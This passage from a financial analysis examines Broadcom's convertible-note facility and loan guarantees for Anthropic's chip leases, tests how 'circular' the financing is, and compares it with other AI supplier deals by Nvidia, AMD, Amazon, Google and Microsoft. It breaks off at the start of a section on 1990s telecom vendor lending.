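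Those yields are only an illustration, but rates that Broadcom and Anthropic have disclosed give a rough upper limit on the guarantee's savings. In normal conditions, Anthropic would pay 9% on notes issued to Broadcom, which have little known collateral behind them. Broadcom's own notes issued in 2025 and due in 2030 have coupons between 4.2% and 5.05%. If the guarantee let the SPV borrow at Broadcom's rates instead of Anthropic's 9%, it would pay roughly four to five percentage points less, saving about $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion over five years on the October loan.

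The actual saving is probably well below that. First-lien lenders have a claim on the racks, so they would charge less than 9% even without a guarantee. The SPV is also unlikely to borrow quite as cheaply as Broadcom did in 2025, because rates have since risen and the guarantee pays only after a default and a sale of the racks.

In another respect, any estimate based on interest rates is too low, because it assumes that Anthropic could have raised the same amount without Broadcom at a higher rate. Some banks came close to leaving, and without Broadcom they might have lent much less or nothing. Anthropic would then have had to spend its own cash, raise other money or take fewer chips. Because Anthropic needs capacity quickly, getting the loan may matter more to it than saving a few percentage points of interest.

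### Who is underwriting the chips

Broadcom presents these financings as evidence that outside investors believe in the business. In Broadcom's October announcement, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Tan said that the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". On this view, outside partners assess the risk of financing the chips and accept the loss if they are wrong, while Broadcom supplies the technology.

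Outside investors provide the cash and take the first losses. In the June deal, the $800 million of equity absorbs losses first, and the $29 billion backstop leaves about $6 billion of debt uncovered. If that debt ranks below the supported part, outsiders would lose nearly $7 billion, or about 19% of the SPV's funding, before Broadcom paid anything. In the October deal, the second lien is about $19.5 billion, or 31%. Outside investors therefore seem to carry a larger share of the risk in October than in June, even though the banks also got firmer protection.

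Broadcom bears most of the loss if the chips are worth very little. October's first-lien lenders lose money only if Anthropic defaults, the racks sell for too little to repay them, and Broadcom then fails to make up the difference, so they are mainly assessing whether Broadcom can pay. Their willingness to lend is weak evidence of whether they expect Anthropic to succeed or its chips to hold their value.

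The junior lenders have no guarantee, so their decision is better evidence for Tan's claim. Blackstone has committed $9 billion. However, the announcement describes Blackstone as the only provider of the "committed portion" of the second lien, which suggests that nobody had yet firmly committed to the remaining half or so. As of 26 October, then, outsiders had firmly promised about $9 billion without Broadcom's support, out of $63 billion.

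That is still a large sum to lend against chips that will lose value quickly. It shows that at least one experienced investor will take the risk for a high enough return, but not that investors would finance the whole $63 billion on the strength of Anthropic's business.

### Whether the notes can pay this rent

The notes can settle only rent owed to Broadcom, but in the June and October deals the rent goes to an SPV. On the plainest reading, Anthropic must therefore pay that rent in cash.

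The dates make it unclear whether the note agreement covers the June leases. The agreement took effect on 31 March, more than two months before Broadcom arranged for Apollo to take on those leases. If Broadcom was the lessor when it signed the note agreement, the contract could have continued to cover the leases after the transfer, or it could have excluded them from then on. The October racks are also part of the capacity agreement that Broadcom announced in April, about a week after the note agreement took effect. Neither Broadcom's disclosures nor the published accounts of Anthropic's contracts resolve the uncertainty.

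If the notes do cover SPV rent, Broadcom or a financing partner it named would have to pay the SPV in cash and take a note from Anthropic in return, because the SPV's lenders cannot repay their own investors with Anthropic's notes. If Broadcom paid a $2 billion rent bill this way, its guarantee would shrink because the SPV had received its rent, but Broadcom would have lent Anthropic $2 billion.

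If the notes cover only leases that Broadcom keeps, Anthropic may still have enough eligible rent to use the whole facility. At the June price per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 gigawatts, about half of the 3.5 gigawatts in the April agreement. If the $125.2 billion lease covers all 3.5 gigawatts, about $60 billion of rent would remain outside the October SPV, which is more than the $42 billion limit. The estimate is rough because prices may differ between the two deals and Broadcom could move more leases to SPVs later.

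Broadcom could lose the full amount of both the notes and the guarantees if they cover different leases. If they cover some of the same rent, adding the two maximums would count part of the risk twice.

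## When supplier lending is circular

Critics tend to call both Broadcom's notes and its guarantees "circular" deals, a label older than either. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, observed that almost every article about fears of an AI bust mentioned the circular deals among AI developers, computing providers and chipmakers. But people apply the word to loans, share purchases and fraud, which have very different consequences.

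### What the word covers

Vendor financing includes both a supplier's own credit to its customers and its guarantees of other lenders' credit. Financing is circular when money or credit from a supplier returns to it as payment for its goods. The two overlap when, for example, a tractor maker lends a farmer $100,000 to buy one of its tractors. If the tractor maker instead guarantees a bank's loan to the farmer, the bank's money pays for the tractor, and the tractor maker pays only if the farmer defaults. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a research group's study of Anthropic's chip and data centre loans, calls such an arrangement "vendor-supported financing". If the tractor maker buys shares in a farming company that spends the proceeds on its tractors, the financing is circular but involves no credit.

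Under these definitions, every direct loan from a supplier for its own goods is circular, including ordinary trade credit, which is an unpaid invoice. In retailing, according to Petersen and Rajan's *Trade Credit* (1996), the customer usually gets 2% off for paying within 10 days and otherwise owes the full amount on day 30. A customer who passes up the discount is borrowing for 20 days at about 43.5% a year. Trade credit lasts weeks, so the supplier soon finds out whether the customer can pay. With a note, Broadcom might have to wait years to find out, because Anthropic adds the interest to the debt.

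An equity stake creates no debt. Anthropic does not have to repay the $1.0 billion that Broadcom invested in its shares in November, and it can spend the money on Nvidia's chips. A convertible note is a loan that may later convert into equity.

A volume rebate is a price cut that a customer earns by buying enough. With a $10 rebate on a $100 chip, the customer pays $90 and owes nothing more. A loan has to be repaid, but a loan at a below-market rate contains a hidden rebate. Suppose Anthropic settles $1 billion of rent with a 9% note and repays $1.56 billion five years later. If other lenders would have charged it 12%, that repayment is worth only $864 million today, so Broadcom has in effect cut the rent by 14%. If Anthropic could have borrowed elsewhere at 7%, the note raises the effective rent by 10%.

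In a sham called round-tripping, company A pays company B $100 for advice it doesn't need, B pays A $100 for software it won't use, and each reports $100 of sales, though neither has found a real customer. In the Broadcom financing, Anthropic gets working machines that it needs to run Claude, and any note would be a real debt, so calling the financing circular is not an accusation of fraud.

### Why suppliers lend at all

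Banks specialise in lending, so it is a bit of a puzzle that manufacturers lend so much. Economists have offered several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same loan.

One reason suppliers lend is price discrimination. According to Murfin and Pratt's *Captive Finance and the Coase Conjecture*, Brennan, Maksimovic and Zechner (1988) developed a theory in which a supplier uses credit to charge rich and poor customers different prices. Suppose a machine costs $60 to make and sells for $100. The maker would sell one more for $93, but not if all its existing customers then demanded the same price. It can offer everyone a one-year loan at 12%. A customer whose bank charges 6% will pay cash. A customer whose bank charges 20% will take the loan, and the $112 it owes next year is worth about $93 to it now. Petersen and Rajan point out that this appeals most to suppliers with wide margins,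 because they gain a lot from each extra sale.

A supplier may also be better placed than a bank to lend. It learns how a customer is doing from the size and timing of its orders. It can threaten to stop deliveries, and if the customer defaults, it can take back the goods and sell them through its usual channels. Petersen and Rajan tested ideas like these on a survey of 3,404 American businesses with fewer than 500 employees. Firms relied more on their suppliers when banks would not lend to them, and firms with better access to bank credit gave more credit to their own customers. These businesses are very different from Anthropic, but one of the paper's explanations still applies well. A supplier that expects years of sales to a customer has an "implicit equity stake" in the customer's survival, and may lend to protect that stake.

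Suppliers regularly lend goods but hardly ever lend cash. *In-Kind Finance* (Burkart and Ellingsen, 2004) argues that this is because borrowers can misuse cash more easily. In its model, an owner who diverts $1 of borrowed cash gets a private benefit of φ dollars, while one who diverts $1 of goods gets only βφ, where β is less than 1. If φ is 0.8 and β is 0.25, diverting $100 of cash is worth $80 to the owner and diverting $100 of goods is worth $20. The supplier can therefore lend where a bank would hesitate. Its credit can even make the bank lend more, because extra goods add more to the owner's return from running the business honestly than to the return from cheating.

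β is low for services, for specialised machinery and for anything with little second-hand value. But the supplier loses its advantage once the customer has turned the goods into something it can easily sell, so Burkart and Ellingsen predict that credit from suppliers will be short.

Makers of durable goods may have a further motive to lend to their customers. Someone who buys an expensive machine has to worry that the maker will later produce too many and drive down its resale price. Murfin and Pratt argue that a maker that lends against its machines gives itself a reason to limit future production and keep resale prices high.

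### Which of these reasons fit the notes

Burkart and Ellingsen's theory explains the ban on cash. Anthropic can't sell a leased TPU, and nobody can store an hour of computing, so β is close to zero. The theory does not explain why the credit lasts so long. By the time Anthropic issued a note, it would already have used the quarter's computing and sold some of the results to its customers. It would also have the cash it saved on rent, which it could misuse as easily as any other cash.

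The ability to repossess machines gives Broadcom a reason to lease them but little reason to accept notes, since it can't take machines back over rent that a note has settled. Repossession explains the guarantees better, because they give Broadcom rights over the racks after a default. The October guarantee also gives Broadcom the motive that Murfin and Pratt describe, to keep resale prices up, because it costs Broadcom more when used racks sell for less. But Broadcom can hardly act on that motive, because it makes its money from new chips, and Nvidia would still release its next generation if Broadcom held back its own.

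The threat to stop deliveries is also weak. Petersen and Rajan note that it is most credible when the customer accounts for a small share of the supplier's sales, and Anthropic is about to become Broadcom's biggest customer for custom chips. But a decision to issue the notes at 9% could give Broadcom an early sign of strain, much as a small business reveals that it is short of cash when it stops taking early-payment discounts.

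Broadcom negotiates the rent privately, so it could offer Anthropic a special price without extending credit. The notes make the effective price vary over time. Anthropic will pay cash while it can raise money for less than 9%. If other lenders charge more than that, the notes become a discount, which grows as Anthropic's credit gets worse, at least until a breach raises the rate on new notes to 13%.

 

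Broadcom's hope of future sales to Anthropic explains the notes better than any other motive in these papers. Broadcom would lose years of revenue if Anthropic failed, which gives it an informal interest in Anthropic's survival. The right to convert the notes into shares makes that interest formal. Broadcom also resembles the well-funded firms in Petersen and Rajan's survey that pass credit on to their customers, because it has borrowed at far lower rates than it would charge Anthropic.

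Rivalry with Nvidia probably matters as well. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters in a story carried by KSL that Nvidia was committing a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". This motive is less reassuring. Ehsan (2026) remarks in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion* that matching a rival's financing protects market share but reveals little about how carefully the lender has judged the loan.

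### Four tests of circularity

Any loan a supplier makes for its own goods is circular by definition, so the more useful question is how circular a deal is. Four tests help answer it.

1. Does the supplier's credit return to it as payment?
2. Would the customer have bought the goods anyway?
3. Will the money for repayment come from outside the loop?
4. Who bears the loss if the customer can't pay?

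| Test | Notes, before any issue | Notes, once issued | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit returns as payment | No | Yes, immediately | Only lenders' cash does, unless Anthropic defaults |
| Customer would have bought anyway | Probably, but perhaps less | Depends on Anthropic's cash at the time | In part, and perhaps later |
| Repayment from outside | Nothing to repay | Possibly, after years | Yes, if customers' money covers the rent |
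| Who bears the loss | Nobody has lent yet | Broadcom, beyond the restricted cash | Outside investors first, then Broadcom |

Under the notes, Broadcom would accept a promise from Anthropic instead of rent, so no cash would move. This makes the arrangement more circular than in Ehsan's description, where Broadcom's loan returns to it as cash. If Broadcom named a financing partner that paid cash for the notes, outside money would enter the arrangement, and the notes would look more like the guaranteed loans.

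The second test is harder to apply because it depends on what Anthropic would have done without the credit. Even an unused facility can increase demand. When Anthropic agreed to take the new capacity, an average year's rent was not far below its run-rate revenue. A company in that position can more safely sign for a lot of chips if it knows it can put off a third of the bill. But Anthropic gave customer growth as its reason for the order, and by May its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, according to Epoch AI. That revenue makes the reason believable, even though any company announcing a huge order would say its customers need it.

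A note that Anthropic issues when it already owes the rent doesn't cause a new purchase. If Anthropic has plenty of cash at that point, it would presumably have kept the chips and paid for them without the note. If it is short of cash, the note may be all that keeps it from missing a payment or trying to hand capacity back.

The evidence on the guarantees is better, because some investors lent without one. Epoch AI divides the June debt into $6 billion at one percentage point above US Treasury yields, $24 billion at 5.75% and $4.5 billion at 8.5%. Broadcom supports only the first two. Paying 8.5% on the $24 billion as well would have added about $660 million a year in interest with the loan fully drawn, or 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Anthropic could have afforded that, but it is much less clear that anyone would have lent it the whole $34.5 billion without Broadcom's support,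 since the unprotected lenders provided only 13% of it and the October banks held out for a stronger promise.

On the third test, Broadcom's money is a trivial part of what Anthropic has available to spend. Its $1.0 billion share purchase was less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in November. But the loop looks bigger if it includes Anthropic's other suppliers. Rijo found in the IPO exhibits that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google also pays Broadcom for its work on TPUs, so if Anthropic used Google's money to pay rent to Broadcom, the money would stay within the small group of companies that make and use the chip. Only payments from Claude's users, or from investors who sell nothing to Anthropic, clearly come from outside the loop.

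Time matters here too. The SPVs' lenders will notice fairly soon if the cash rent runs short, whereas a note gives no such warning.

In June, the lenders on the guaranteed loans agreed to release their money in about 16 stages as racks arrived, so the debt should never get far ahead of the equipment that secures it. Outsiders also take the first losses on these loans, but none would do so on the notes. The notes, if issued, would therefore be the most circular part of the financing. The guarantees are larger, however, with combined limits of about $72.5 billion, and are already helping to pay for chips.

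### The argument that circular financing does harm

Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, called the June guarantee a risky move. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, made a broader attack on vendor financing in AI, with Nvidia as the main target. The general case against such deals has four premises:

1. The supplier's credit pays for the supplier's own goods.
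2. The customer therefore takes more goods than it otherwise would.
3. Investors and other suppliers mistake the extra sales for end demand, meaning what the AI company's own customers pay for its services, and they build too much.
4. If end demand then falls short, the supplier loses its customer and its loans together.

Those who dispute this argument usually accept its first premise but deny that it matters. Carmakers and aircraft makers have financed their customers for decades, and Murfin and Pratt describe such lending as ubiquitous for durable goods, so supplier credit isn't harmful in itself. But a carmaker lends to many drivers, who pay monthly from wages that mostly don't depend on the car industry, and it can resell a repossessed car to almost anyone. Aircraft makers are a closer match because they have fewer and financially weaker customers, but an airliner stays useful for decades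 and another airline can fly it. These precedents therefore offer little reassurance about Broadcom's promise of up to $42 billion of credit to one company, with no cash interest, for the use of machines that may be outdated in a few years.

As for the second premise, extra purchases are not necessarily bad. In Burkart and Ellingsen's model, a firm with too little money of its own invests less than it should because lenders fear it will misuse their cash. Supplier credit brings its investment closer to the right amount. A young company with fast-growing revenue might well be in that position. However, the model assumes that the price of the firm's output is known. The worry about AI is that nobody knows what all this computing will sell for, and supplier credit can't remove that uncertainty.

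Disclosure partly answers the third premise, because anyone can now read that the notes exist and what they are for, and investors can allow for them. But the agreement was in force for six months before it became public, and other companies in the supply chain were making plans during that time. The premise also holds only if notes, or purchases that depended on a guarantee, have raised sales meaningfully. The notes can't do so directly until Anthropic issues them.

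Ehsan's fourth premise is that if Anthropic gets into financial trouble, Broadcom loses both the sale and the loan. Broadcom would lose the future sales even if it had never lent, so the financing adds only the loss on the credit, and Broadcom charges for that risk. A supplier that is also a lender can help a customer through a bad year by accepting notes for a few quarters when a bank would have stopped lending. But it has the same incentive to keep lending to a customer that won't recover, as some telecom equipment makers did around 2000.

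The second and fourth premises are also related. If Anthropic could have bought the chips without the credit, it probably won't default. The danger is that Anthropic needs the credit and then fails. Anthropic is most likely to issue notes when other funding is scarce or expensive, which is also when Broadcom is most likely to have to pay on its guarantees. Broadcom could then be accepting notes instead of cash on some leases while lenders call on it to cover losses on others.

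## How other AI supplier deals compare

Broadcom is one of several suppliers that put money into the AI companies that buy from them. Nvidia buys shares in its customers and has promised to rent capacity that one of them cannot sell. AMD has offered a customer shares in AMD. Amazon and Google have each bought both shares and convertible notes. The companies have revised several of these deals since announcing them, so the sums first announced are a poor guide to what anyone owes today.

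### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, which usually doesn't oblige either side to complete the deal. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt went into use.

Later talks give a rough idea of what OpenAI would have spent in return. In July 2026, Nvidia discussed financing $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, according to *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026). At that price, $35 billion a gigawatt, Nvidia would have invested about $29 for every $100 of chips it sold, and OpenAI would have needed other money for the rest.

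The companies never turned the letter into a contract on those terms. Instead, Nvidia agreed in February 2026 to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares as part of a larger funding round. Nvidia would lose its investment if OpenAI failed. But OpenAI has no debt to repay, and Nvidia no longer has to invest more each time OpenAI installs Nvidia chips.

In the Ohio talks, Nvidia then considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion to help OpenAI lease computing power at a site that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is developing. By mid-August, Nvidia had signed a smaller guarantee, worth no more than $105 billion according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy to support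 a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts.

Nvidia seems to have cut its guarantee for the OpenAI data center mainly by covering less of the site, although *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) described the change as a retreat. The July proposal worked out at $25 billion a gigawatt, and the signed guarantee works out at $24.7 billion a gigawatt if its $105 billion limit covers only the first phase.

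Nvidia also changed what it was promising, and the signed guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI stopped paying and another company took the space at a similar rent, the buildings would keep most of their value and Nvidia would owe little. Buildings and power connections also stay useful for much longer than chips. The danger is a general slump in AI, when nobody else would want the space.

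On 5 December, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) listed the site's power plants among projects waiting for money, because SB Energy had not yet signed a funding agreement with the government.

### AMD and OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at one cent each.

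OpenAI earns the shares in stages. The first batch depends on the first gigawatt, which AMD planned to deliver in the second half of 2026. The later batches depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price, which has to reach $600 for the last batch. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt.

AMD's deal with OpenAI is a volume rebate paid in shares. AMD lends nothing, and its shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. If OpenAI failed before buying the chips, it would not earn the shares, and AMD would lose future sales but have no bad loan. OpenAI could also sell the shares it had earned and spend the proceeds on more AMD chips, in which case the investors who bought those shares would be funding some of AMD's sales.

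Under a July 2026 hardware supply agreement, AMD committed to buy up to $5.0 billion of Anthropic's stock. Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that AMD bought $2.5 billion of that at the IPO. AMD pays cash for the stock and would lose the money if Anthropic failed.

### Nvidia and CoreWeave

CoreWeave fills data centres with Nvidia's processors and rents them to AI companies. In September 2025, it disclosed that Nvidia would buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. The order has an initial value of $6.3 billion and runs to April 2032. Nvidia already owned CoreWeave shares and bought $2 billion more in January 2026.

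If AI companies want less computing than CoreWeave expected, Nvidia has to rent CoreWeave's spare machines, even if CoreWeave is paying all its bills. Broadcom, by contrast, has to pay on its guarantees only if Anthropic defaults.

When Nvidia rents back chips it sold to CoreWeave, it at least gets computing it can use for its own research. But the arrangement makes Nvidia's sales a less reliable measure of demand from AI companies, because those chips count as sales even though no AI company wanted them.

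CoreWeave's loans show that a rich customer's promise to pay can reassure lenders, as a chip supplier's backing can. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion at about 7% against a contract with Meta, and with some exceptions the lenders have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave. For a separate $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave guaranteed itself, lenders would finance only 70% of the cost of the processors. Cape Fear Advisors put the rates on CoreWeave's loans at 7% to 15%. In Broadcom's deals, Anthropic is itself the customer leasing the chips, so the lenders relied on Broadcom instead.

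Nvidia may repeat the arrangement. A borrower called ZanKore plans a $3.1 billion loan that depends partly on an Nvidia contract for unsold capacity, but the contract's terms were still unfinished in early December.

### Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and most of that investment has since produced a very large gain. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed over $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, Fortune (2026) reported. That commitment is at least $110.0 billion, according to the prospectus.

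Part of Amazon's promise is a credit facility. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the credit becomes available in steps as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would put the expiry in May 2029. Anthropic redacted the number of capacity units each step requires.

Amazon now has more at stake as an investor in Anthropic than as its supplier. In its end-of-September accounts, it valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion, more than twice Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon.

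Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which are also blacked out, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google. The same agreement let Google buy up to $10 billion of stock at the IPO price, and Google used the whole option in November. Every dollar it spent on the shares reduced the amount it might later have to provide under its financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

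Microsoft and Nvidia announced a deal with Anthropic in November 2025. Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Money could therefore go from Nvidia to Anthropic, then to Microsoft, and back to Nvidia. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft has since grown to at least $47.2 billion, to be paid by June 2033.

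At the IPO, Nvidia bought $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares and Microsoft bought $1.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors suggested that Nvidia was fulfilling its promise from the previous year. But *Anthropic IPO Preview* says that a funding round in February already included "a portion" of the Microsoft and Nvidia money. If so, some of Nvidia's $10.0 billion was new investment beyond the original deal.

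Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft for capacity whether or not it uses it. But it pays as they deliver, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), so a late data centre also delays payment. Some of Anthropic's other commitments are much less firm. Of the $895.4 billion of purchases and leases in its filing of 2 November, $213.8 billion can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as another company's financing.

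### The $77 billion of convertible notes

Google, Amazon and Broadcom have together agreed to accept up to $77 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, according to reports on the prospectus. Broadcom's $42 billion is 55% of that, which leaves $35 billion for Google and Amazon.

The most likely split is $20 billion for Google and $15 billion for Amazon. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company" that Cape Fear Advisors identified as Anthropic. Amazon had invested $18 billion by its latest quarterly report, according to EconoTimes. That is $5 billion more than its earlier $8 billion and April's $5 billion combined. The additional $5 billion would leave $15 billion of the $20 billion Amazon promised.

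The total has probably fallen. If it included Google's full facility before the IPO, Google's $10 billion share purchase reduces it to about $67 billion. Broadcom would then account for 63% of the remaining credit.

The three lenders release money on different conditions. Google lends after Anthropic's revenue grows, when Anthropic's customers are already paying more. Amazon lends as new capacity arrives, which is also when Anthropic's bills rise. Broadcom accepts notes when rent is due, whatever Anthropic's revenue, as long as Anthropic has met the agreement's other terms. Broadcom's credit is therefore the most useful of the three to Anthropic in a bad year, and the most likely to support purchases that spending by Anthropic's customers doesn't justify.

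### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

On 10 August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing over time. The money would come from third parties and reach Nvidia's customers through special purpose vehicles, much as in Broadcom's deals. A person familiar with the plan told Brush and colleagues that one vehicle might issue tens of billions of dollars of debt at a time.

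Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company might support "up to 25% of an opportunity". *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) described this as residual value support for some projects. If Nvidia supported 25% of the whole $500 billion, it would be promising $125 billion. On a deal the size of Broadcom's $63 billion financing, 25% would be $15.8 billion, compared with the $43.5 billion that Broadcom supports.

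Nvidia has not said whether it or the lenders would take losses first, which matters more than the percentage it guarantees. Suppose a customer defaults with $100 outstanding and the chips sell for $70. If Nvidia covers the first $25 of losses, it pays $25 and the lenders lose $5. If it guarantees only that the chips will sell for at least $25, it pays nothing and the lenders lose $30. Broadcom's October guarantee also sets a minimum sale value, but the minimum would be $72.50 in this example, so Broadcom would pay $2.50 and the investors would lose $27.50.

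Nvidia and the six firms had signed only memorandums of understanding in August, so the $500 billion was a target. Some of it may not be new, because executives said many deals already in progress could count towards it.

By early December, it was still unclear whether the plan had produced anything. Four of the six firms are in the group behind a lease of up to $51.3 billion of graphics processors to SpaceX, but public filings don't show whether the lease is part of the plan. SpaceX is relying on its own credit and putting in 15% of the money first. If the lease is part of the plan, it covers about a tenth of the target, and SpaceX's credit may have mattered more than Nvidia's help.

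### The deals side by side

| Deal | What the supplier gives | What the customer takes on | What triggers the money | Who loses if the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom and Anthropic: notes | Up to $42 billion of credit | $125.2 billion lease over five years | Rent falling due | Broadcom, beyond the restricted cash |
| Broadcom and Anthropic: guarantees | Up to about $72.5 billion of support for lenders | Rent to two SPVs | A default by Anthropic | Outside investors first, then Broadcom |
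| Nvidia and OpenAI: 2025 letter, since replaced by a $30 billion share purchase | Up to $100 billion for shares | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | Each gigawatt in use | Nvidia, as a shareholder |
| Nvidia and OpenAI: Ohio | Guarantee of up to $105 billion | Lease of computing capacity | A shortfall in the data centres' value | Nvidia up to its limit, then owners and lenders |
| AMD and OpenAI | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | OpenAI's purchases and AMD's share price | AMD loses sales but has lent nothing |
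| Nvidia and CoreWeave | Share purchases and a promise to buy unsold capacity, initially $6.3 billion | Nvidia chips, with no published minimum | Capacity that CoreWeave can't sell | CoreWeave's lenders and shareholders, including Nvidia |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $33 billion, in notes and shares | At least $110.0 billion of cloud services | For the credit facility, Amazon's delivery of capacity | Amazon |
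| Google and Anthropic | $30 billion tied to targets, besides earlier investments | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services | Anthropic's revenue | Google |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion for shares | At least $47.2 billion of Azure services | Anthropic's share sales | Microsoft and Nvidia, as shareholders |
| Nvidia and six finance firms | Support for up to 25% of some projects | Leases still to be agreed | Not yet published | Outside investors, and Nvidia up to its share |

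Broadcom's credit is not unusually large relative to what the customer is buying. The note facility is 34% of the rent on the lease. Amazon's $33 billion is 30% of Anthropic's minimum spending with it, Google's $30 billion is 25%, and Microsoft's $5 billion is only 11%. The amount in Nvidia's letter to OpenAI would have been about 29% of the price of the chips.

A supplier with wide profit margins can survive losing that much. If it makes a machine for $40, sells it for $100 and accepts $34 of that in notes, it still earns $26 in cash if the notes become worthless. If the machine cost $70 to make, it would lose $4. The same share of credit is therefore riskier for a company that supplies whole racks, because it has to buy many of the parts from others.

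### What is unusual about Broadcom's deal

Most of the other suppliers take shares in the customer, which the customer doesn't have to repay. If Anthropic had a poor year, Nvidia's stake in it would lose value, but Anthropic's bills would stay the same. Broadcom's notes would add as much as $42 billion, plus interest, to Anthropic's debts. Creditors collect before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so Broadcom is better protected, but the debt also makes a bankruptcy more likely.

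Two other suppliers, Google and Amazon, have also agreed to lend to Anthropic by accepting its notes. But Amazon's older notes are now much like shares because they convert at a small fraction of the IPO price. Amazon still holds some of them as debt mainly because a 12% cap on its stake keeps it from converting them all at once.

The most distinctive part of the agreement is that Anthropic can use Broadcom's credit only to pay rent it owes Broadcom. No other deal in the table ties the supplier's money so tightly to the supplier's sales. Nvidia's share purchases give customers cash that they can spend on anything, and AMD's warrant gives OpenAI shares that it can sell.

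Guarantees to outside lenders have become more common since Broadcom gave its first one in June. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee has a higher limit than Broadcom's two combined. But Nvidia is backing buildings, while Broadcom is backing chips that will lose value within a few years. Broadcom's guarantees and notes also all depend on the same customer. Nvidia has spread its support across more companies, which helps if one of them fails for its own reasons but not much if demand for AI falls everywhere.

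### Whether Broadcom is following Nvidia

Goldberg, the Seaport analyst, thinks that Nvidia's spending forced Broadcom to offer credit, and Reuters also compared the note facility with Nvidia's use of its financial strength to sell chips. The dates support this for the notes, because Broadcom signed the agreement in March 2026, after Nvidia had made its promises to CoreWeave and OpenAI. An AI company choosing between suppliers would naturally have asked Broadcom what financing it could offer.

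Broadcom moved first on financing with outside money. It announced its platform with Apollo and Blackstone on 9 June, two months before Nvidia announced a plan that includes both firms. Broadcom may have started by copying Nvidia, but by the summer each company was responding to the other. This competition could push both to offer more generous terms than they otherwise would.

Some analysts welcomed Nvidia's move. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley argued that it eased worries about circular financing, because outside investors would supply most of the money and Nvidia's part would be limited. His argument is weaker for Broadcom, which supports most of the debt in both of its big financings, even though outside investors supply the cash. It doesn't apply to any notes that Broadcom keeps.

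Vivek Arya of Bank of America largely agreed with Moore and added that Nvidia's processors make good collateral because owners can move them between operators and Nvidia's CUDA software can extend their useful lives. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) also accepted that older Nvidia chips have kept value as collateral, but warned that lenders are assuming no AI company will find a far more efficient way to compute. TPUs depend on Google's software, and far fewer companies have built their systems around them, so a lender that repossessed a rack of TPUs would have fewer possible buyers. This may be one reason Broadcom had to promise so much more than the 25% Nvidia has suggested.

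Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Nvidia's support "in a certain sense, a price cut", since Nvidia gives up some profit to make its customers' borrowing cheaper. He worries more about where the money comes from. Much of it would belong to insurers and pension funds, which have to keep it safe and are less able to absorb a bad bet on AI than a technology company spending its own profits. Broadcom's guarantees attract the same kinds of lender, but if Broadcom keeps the notes, its own shareholders bear any loss.

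Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management also saw Nvidia's plan as a way to make chips cheaper without cutting their price, but thought it would make future demand depend more on the credit markets. If lenders stopped lending, customers who needed loans would stop ordering. The note facility would soften that effect for Broadcom, because Anthropic could keep paying rent with notes after outside lenders pulled out. Broadcom's sales would then hold up longer than Nvidia's, but more of what it received for them would be promises from Anthropic.

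## The telecom equipment makers' loans, 1996 to 2002

At the end of the 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent billions of dollars to new phone and data carriers, which used the money to buy the lenders' equipment. Many of the carriers went bankrupt in 2000 and 2001, and critics of AI financing often cite the losses as a warning. The warning applies to Broadcom only if its deals with Anthropic share the features that made the telecom loans go bad.

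### How equipment makers became lenders

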